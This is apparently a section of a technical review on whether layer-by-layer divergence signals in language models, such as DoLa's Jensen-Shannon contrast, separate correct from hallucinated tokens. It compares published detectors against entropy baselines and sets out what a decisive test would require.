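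Hashimoto and colleagues report SLED only for Llama2-7B-Chat, where it appears far worse. On the five combinations with SLED results, it averaged −28.0 by probability, compared with 31.2 for vanilla decoding, and 6.0 by entropy, compared with 22.7. But the probability figures are suspect. They define that measure as the negative logarithm of the output's probability, which can't be below zero, yet SLED's average on TriviaQA is about −1,721. The code probably added up raw logits instead of log-probabilities, so the probability figures are weak evidence about whether SLED itself damages a model's confidence.

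## Direct tests: does the divergence tell correct tokens from fabricated ones?

To test whether the divergence is larger at fabricated tokens than at correct ones, researchers need to measure it at tokens labelled correct or fabricated. Few have done this, and benchmark scores don't show whether the difference exists.

### What a decisive test would need

Suppose a researcher asks a model several thousand factual questions and lets it answer freely, with no reference text to copy from. Annotators mark each token that makes a claim false. The researcher computes the JSD between the final layer's prediction and each early layer's readout, and reports one AUROC per layer.

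The test has to use answers the model generated itself. An easier design shows the model two ready-made sentences, one true and one false, and compares its internal states. But this design can't test the JSD at the token that matters most, the first one where the sentences differ. The JSD compares two predictions made from the text before that token, and that text is identical in both sentences. If one sentence gives the year as 1985 and the other as 1987, the JSD can differ only after the first token where the years differ.

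The researcher also has to compare tokens of the same type, for instance by keeping only the first token of each name, date or place. Otherwise the score may only separate names from ordinary words.

Finally, a direct test needs a baseline, such as the entropy of the final layer's prediction or the probability of its top token. Both take almost no compute, and both overlap with the JSD, which depends only on the final prediction when the early readout is flat. A useful test therefore checks whether entropy and JSD together flag errors better than entropy alone, on questions not used to fit the combination.

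With 2,000 names, 600 of them wrong, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.014, which is usually small enough to distinguish a real difference of 0.05 between two scores from noise. No published study appears to meet all of these conditions, but several meet some of them.

### Right and wrong answers about the same fact

The most careful comparison of right and wrong answers is *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024). They used COUNTERFACT, a dataset of facts such as a person's profession, and wrote more than 30,000 prompts covering the same facts in different words. They then selected facts that Llama2-7B-chat, a 32-layer model, got right with one wording and wrong with another. Since the model had answered correctly at least once, the wrong answers can't be due to the fact being missing from the model.

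One of the facts is that Isaac Barrow was a mathematician. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", but when the prompt was "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that his field was not clear from the biographical information provided.

For each pair, the team tracked the probability of the answer's first token through the layers, using both the logit lens and the tuned lens. Under the tuned lens, correct tokens became visible around layer 20 on average, later than wrong tokens. Under the logit lens, correct tokens also rose well before the end, but wrong tokens became visible only in the last two layers.

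Jiang and colleagues did not compute a JSD, but their curves suggest how it would behave. The numbers below are invented to match the general shape of those curves. The wrong answer ends with a lower probability than the right one, as they report, and all other tokens are grouped into a single entry.

| Lens | Contrast layer | Right token, early to final | JSD | Wrong token, early to final | JSD |
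|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 12 | 0.01 to 0.9 | 0.499 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.193 |
| Logit | 24 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.177 |
| Tuned | 12 | 0.01 to 0.9 | 0.499 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.021 |
| Tuned | 24 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.005 |

With layer 12 as the contrast layer, the right answer has the larger divergence under either lens. With layer 24, the wrong answer has the larger divergence under the logit lens, and the two hardly differ under the tuned lens. The same answers could therefore give an AUROC well above, well below or close to 0.5, depending on the layer and the lens.

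The same experiment gives evidence on whether late layers overwrite correct answers. Under the logit lens, at the layer where the correct token did best, it ranked first in 31% of the failed cases, averaged over the kinds of fact. When the model answered correctly, the figure was 78%. In most failures, then, the correct token never ranked first, but in a minority it did and later layers suppressed it.

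Jiang and colleagues attributed the errors more to the feed-forward networks than to attention. In failed cases, these networks lowered the probability of the correct answer and, in the final layer, raised the probability of the wrong one. Halawi and colleagues had attributed errors to late attention heads, but their prompts contained false examples to copy, and Jiang and colleagues' prompts did not.

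Jiang and colleagues also trained a classifier on the output token's curve across layers, which flagged wrong answers with a success rate of 88%. This is the strongest result for a layer-by-layer signal on a model's own answers, but it doesn't test the JSD. Unlike an AUROC, a success rate also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. The curve presumably ends with the final layer's own probability, which was lower for wrong answers, and I can't tell how well a classifier using only that probability would have done.

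The wrong outputs were also mixed. In a sample of about 200, 53% named an incorrect entity, 28% were irrelevant and 19% expressed uncertainty. In the Barrow example, the first token of the wrong output is "not", so comparing its curve with the one for "mathematics" involves a function word and a content word as well as a wrong answer and a right one.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) compares how well the correct first token can be decoded at intermediate layers with its rank at the final readout, in cases where the model wrote something else. This is a good way to study overwriting, but it needs the correct answer in advance, which a detector never has.

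### When the truth is in a text or a picture

Many systems search for documents and paste them into the prompt before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In this setting, a hallucination is a statement that the documents don't support, and the model's own knowledge can cause it.

*ReDeEP* (2024) detects hallucinations in answers based on retrieved text by computing two scores. The external context score measures how far attention draws on the retrieved text, and the parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network adds from the model's weights. *SEReDeEP* (2025), a later variant, describes the parametric knowledge score as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the logit-lens readouts just before and just after a layer's feed-forward network. A regression combines the two scores to predict whether the answer is a hallucination.

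The experiment behind the method compared cases where the model knew the truthful answer with cases where it hallucinated. Certain feed-forward networks, which the paper calls Knowledge FFNs, added more to the prediction in the hallucinated cases. A large divergence was therefore associated with error, whereas DoLa uses it as a sign of knowledge.

A simple reason is that the JSD measures how far the feed-forward network changes the existing prediction, and that change is small when the prediction already matches the retrieved text. Suppose the retrieved text contains the right name and attention has already raised its probability to 0.9. If the network then raises it to 0.95, the JSD is only 0.005, however much information about the subject the network stores. If the network instead raises the probability of an unsupported name from 0.1 to 0.6, the JSD is 0.148.

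Some of the gap may also reflect a difference in difficulty, because one set contains only facts the model knows. *InterpDetect* (2025) reuses the score but moves away from single tokens, arguing that token-level scores take a lot of compute and don't fully capture the context.

*SAKED* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) links hallucination in vision-language models to a jump in divergence between neighbouring layers. It applies the logit lens at every layer and compares each layer's prediction with the previous layer's by computing $JSD(q_\ell\,\|\,q_{\ell-1})$. In its example, the open model LLaVA-1.5 captioned a picture of a bus and hallucinated the word "people". At that word, the divergence was stable from layer 24 to 27, then rose sharply around layer 28.

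The decoder, also called SAKED, combines this measure with two others based on which parts of the image the model attends to. It then subtracts the logits of the least stable layer from those of the most stable one. A large change between layers therefore makes a layer count as less stable, and the reference layer need not be the last.

The evidence that instability marks hallucination consists mainly of example figures, and Li, Kong and colleagues give no AUROC for the cross-layer measure. In the bus example, the four most probable tokens at the final layer were "passengers", "people", "bus" and "ben". "Passengers" and "people" mean nearly the same thing here, so part of the jump could come from a switch between two wordings of the same false claim.

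### Layers that reverse direction

Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, look for layers that undo what the previous layer did. They take the change in token probabilities from one layer to the next, $\Delta_\ell = q_\ell - q_{\ell-1}$, and compute the cosine similarity between successive changes:

$$c_\ell = \cos(\Delta_\ell,\; \Delta_{\ell-1})$$

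They call this the driftance value. A value near 1 means the layer continues in the same direction, and a value near −1 means it reverses.

In the Washington example, suppose one layer moves Seattle, Olympia and the pooled third entry from 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the next layer moves them part of the way back, to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. The cosine between the two moves is −0.93, a strong reversal, but the JSD for the second is only 0.014. If the second layer had moved them a tenth as far, the JSD would be about 0.0001 but the cosine would still be −0.93, because Driftance measures only the direction of a move and the JSD only its size.

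The team skipped the layers of LLaMA3-8B one at a time and measured accuracy on science questions (ARC-Challenge) and arithmetic problems (GSM8K). Removing a layer with negative driftance tended to raise accuracy, except for the final layer. The comparison covers at most 32 layers of one model. The team didn't label any tokens as correct or fabricated, and higher accuracy on these benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean fewer invented facts.

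Their decoder, DeLask, mixes the hidden state of a flagged layer with that of the layer before it. The weight on the flagged layer is meant to fall as the reversal gets stronger, but with the best setting they report, it stays between 0.4975 and 0.4996 for every flagged layer. DeLask in effect takes a plain average of the two states whenever the sign of the driftance triggers an intervention, and the strength of the driftance hardly matters.

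The gains were small. On LLaMA3-8B, MC1 on TruthfulQA rose from 39.7% to 41.7%, or about 17 questions, and GSM8K rose by half a point. Other thresholds for flagging a layer gave MC1 gains of 0.2 to 1.2 points.

### Why the signs clash

These studies disagree about whether a large late change is a good or a bad sign.

| Work | What it measures | Where the truth should come from | What a large value goes with |
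|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | JSD between an early layer and the final one | The model's weights | Names and dates, in one correct answer |
| *ReDeEP* | JSD across one feed-forward network | A retrieved text | Hallucination |
| *SAKED* | JSD between neighbouring layers | A picture | A hallucinated word |
| DeLask | Reversal of direction between layers | The model's weights | Layers whose removal helps |
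| Ryu and colleagues | Fall in a token's probability without certain feed-forward networks | The model's weights | Names and numbers, and more often hallucinated tokens |

Some of the conflict comes from comparing different quantities. A name whose probability rises steadily through the upper layers has a large early-to-final JSD and no reversal, so DoLa and DeLask can both be right about it. The same early-to-final JSD can also come from very different layer-to-layer jumps. Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.8, with all other tokens pooled. The early-to-final JSD is 0.275 however many layers the rise takes. If it takes seven equal steps, no step has a JSD above 0.010, but if it happens in one layer, that layer accounts for the full 0.275. DoLa treats the two cases alike, while SAKED would treat only the sudden rise as suspect.

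The task explains another part. When someone asks for a capital city with no documents attached, the model's weights are the only source of the answer, so a late contribution from them may well be the fact itself. With a retrieved text or a picture, the same contribution competes with the evidence. For example, a model might have learned that a company's head office is in one city, while the document in the prompt reports a move to another. The error then comes from the late layers adding the remembered city. On this account, a large divergence means that the model is drawing on knowledge stored in its weights in all three settings, and the setting determines whether that helps.

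The task can't explain all the results, though. Ryu and colleagues target their decoder at questions and biographies that a model must answer or write from memory, and they still found very high divergence values more often on hallucinated tokens. Jiang and colleagues also used questions without documents, and their logit-lens curves rose at later layers for wrong answers than for right ones.

Depth might explain these results. Successful recall in Llama2-7B-chat happened around layer 20, and wrong answers appeared in the last two layers. Huang and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction in Mistral-7B, where confidently wrong answers settled about one layer later than confidently right ones. The jump in the bus caption came at layer 28. So a rise in the lower or middle part of the upper half of the layers could be a sign of recall, and a rise at the very end could be a sign of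 guessing.

I find this the most plausible way to reconcile the results, but one of DoLa's experiments counts against it. For LLaMA-7B, the best contrast layer on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA was always layer 30. Subtracting that layer rewards answers that gain probability in the last two layers, which is where guesses should appear if this explanation is right. The result may instead come from the ready-made answers and unusual scoring, since the model didn't write the text it was scoring. Only a layer-by-layer test on the model's own answers would separate these possibilities.

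The contradiction is also smaller than it looks in the table, because DoLa's map covers only a correct answer. It doesn't show whether the divergence would be larger or smaller on a wrong name.

### DoLa's contrast as a detector

Two papers from 2026 come closer to a direct comparison because they include DoLa among methods for detecting hallucinations. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 methods on six collections of answers, with Llama-3.3-70B as the main model. In four of the collections, the input contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer, so the study included a control that used only the wording of the two answers, without access to the model.

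The table gives AUROCs. HalluShift, another of the methods, measures the cosine distance between the hidden states at 60% and 85% of the model's depth.

| Collection | Answers in the input | DoLa | Log-probability | HalluShift | Wording control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| MedHallu | Yes | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
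| Legal questions | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| RAGTruth | No | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | – |
| HaluBench | No | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

DoLa is close to chance on all six collections and beats the average log-probability of the answer on four of them, always by a small margin. With 500 items, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.026, so DoLa's lead of 0.06 on HaluBench is suggestive at most. A second table in the same paper reverses the order on TruthfulQA, with 0.530 for DoLa and 0.542 for log-probability.

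The wording control exposes a large artefact. A classifier that Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on hidden states scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but 0.62 when they repeated the test with freely written responses. DoLa scored 0.50 and 0.62 on the collections that do not include answers in the input, and on HaluBench even the wording control did better than DoLa. Classifiers trained on upper-layer hidden states reached 0.91 on HaluBench. Training such a classifier on the differences between layers instead of the layers themselves gave no real improvement (0.915 against 0.911).

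If a larger distance counts as a sign of hallucination, as the definition suggests, then HalluShift's 0.31 on HaluBench means that larger distances went with correct answers. Reversing the sign would give 0.69 on HaluBench but 0.48 on RAGTruth, so a user would need labelled examples to know which way to read the score on a new task. This distance is between hidden states, not predictions, so it is at best loosely related to DoLa's JSD.

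The other set of figures comes from *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026). They are averages over Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which read matched factual and hallucinated texts. The last column gives the AUROC from the answer's word count.

| Dataset | DoLa | Entropy | Perplexity | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.607 | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.546 |
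| HaluEval dialogue | 0.553 | 0.476 | 0.445 | 0.610 |
| FaithDial | 0.579 | 0.536 | 0.560 | 0.511 |
| Mean | 0.580 | 0.529 | 0.533 | 0.556 |

Perplexity measures how unexpected the text is to the model. DoLa has the best mean of the four, but its lead over answer length is only 0.024, and answer length does better on the HaluEval dialogues. A simple classifier trained on hidden states averaged 0.952 on the same texts.

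DoLa's small, repeated lead over the final layer's own scores may be real, but it doesn't show that the JSD detects errors, because neither paper describes how it turned DoLa into a score. The natural choice is to sum the log ratios of final-layer to early-layer probability over the answer's tokens, and that sum depends on which tokens the answer contains. A plain JSD at a given position depends only on the preceding tokens, so it would be the same for two matched texts at the first token where they differ.

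Most of the texts were also not written by the models being tested. RAGTruth and HaluBench came out before Llama-3.3-70B, so other models almost certainly wrote their labelled responses. Lee and colleagues checked how much this matters in a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The hidden-state direction that separated matched factual and hallucinated texts scored 0.477 on text the model had generated, which is no better than chance. A detector may therefore perform differently on a model's own text than on text from other sources.

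### The baseline to beat

The final layer alone gives a modest signal of whether a model's own answers are hallucinated. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) collected 500 answers per dataset from each of ten models in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, and GPT-4.1-nano judged which were hallucinated. The table shows the AUROC of average token entropy for two of the models.

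| Dataset | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.582 | 0.690 |
| CoQA | 0.686 | 0.659 |
| DROP | 0.606 | 0.601 |
| GSM8K | 0.668 | 0.682 |
| NQ-Open | 0.574 | 0.696 |
| SQuAD | 0.652 | 0.748 |
| SVAMP | 0.781 | 0.694 |
| TriviaQA | 0.727 | 0.622 |
| Mean | 0.660 | 0.674 |

The datasets cover biomedical, general-knowledge and reading questions, plus two sets of arithmetic word problems. Villani and colleagues calculated these figures on the full sample, with no held-out data. The average entropy has nothing to fit, so this matters little for it. Their own method combines the average entropy with the highest entropy in the answer. It raised the mean for Llama-3-8B-Instruct only from 0.660 to 0.665.

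A layer divergence would therefore be worth extracting only if it scored well above 0.66 on answers like these or improved on entropy when the two were combined. DoLa's lower scores of 0.50 to 0.62 aren't comparable with that figure. Entropy scored only 0.529 on the matched texts, about 0.13 lower than on the model's own answers. A divergence might gain as much on the model's own answers, but nobody seems to have tested this.

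Scores for single tokens will probably be lower than scores for whole answers. When Villani and colleagues pooled all the tokens from faithful answers and all the tokens from hallucinated ones, the median difference in entropy was 0.19 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55 if the scores are normally distributed. Most tokens in a wrong answer aren't themselves wrong, so labelling the whole answer as hallucinated weakens the signal from the few that are. A comparison between the JSD and entropy therefore has to score both on the same tokens.

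When a model is sure of a false answer, its entropy is as low as for a true one, and Villani and colleagues acknowledge that no test on entropies can tell the two apart. The divergence between early and final layers could still differ if wrong answers emerge in later layers or more abruptly. Huang and colleagues measured a one-layer gap on confident answers, which is a small hint that this happens.

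### Names and hard questions

Two properties of the data can create an apparent link between divergence and error.

A score that only separates names from ordinary words can reach an AUROC of 0.92, as the invented text with 20 entity tokens showed. In Ryu and colleagues' results, a larger share of hallucinated tokens than of other tokens lay above every value of the signal, in all three models. This implies an AUROC above 0.5, but function words among the "other" tokens could produce the same pattern on their own.

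Hard questions cause a similar problem among the names themselves. Models have seen few examples of obscure facts, so they get them wrong more often. *On the Tip of the Tongue* cites theoretical work by Kalai and Vempala (2024), who argue that even a well-calibrated model must hallucinate at some rate on rare facts. Obscure names also tend to be rare words, which early readouts seldom favour, so their divergence is higher for a given final probability. But their final probability is usually lower, which reduces the divergence, so the net effect could go either way.

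Jiang and colleagues asked for the same fact in two ways, which removes much of this problem because the fact is equally obscure in both prompts. They also measured each subject's popularity by visits to its Wikipedia page. Less popular subjects had only slightly more errors, and the kinds of error hardly varied with popularity. Huang and colleagues saw a clearer effect in Mistral-7B, where the true answer ranked much lower for obscure subjects than for well-known ones.

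Question difficulty matters less if the goal is only to flag likely errors, because a divergence that rises on hard questions would still flag many of them. That would not show that the model's layers distinguish a recalled name from a fabricated one, however, and entropy, which also rises when a model is uncertain, might already flag the same errors without any comparison between layers.
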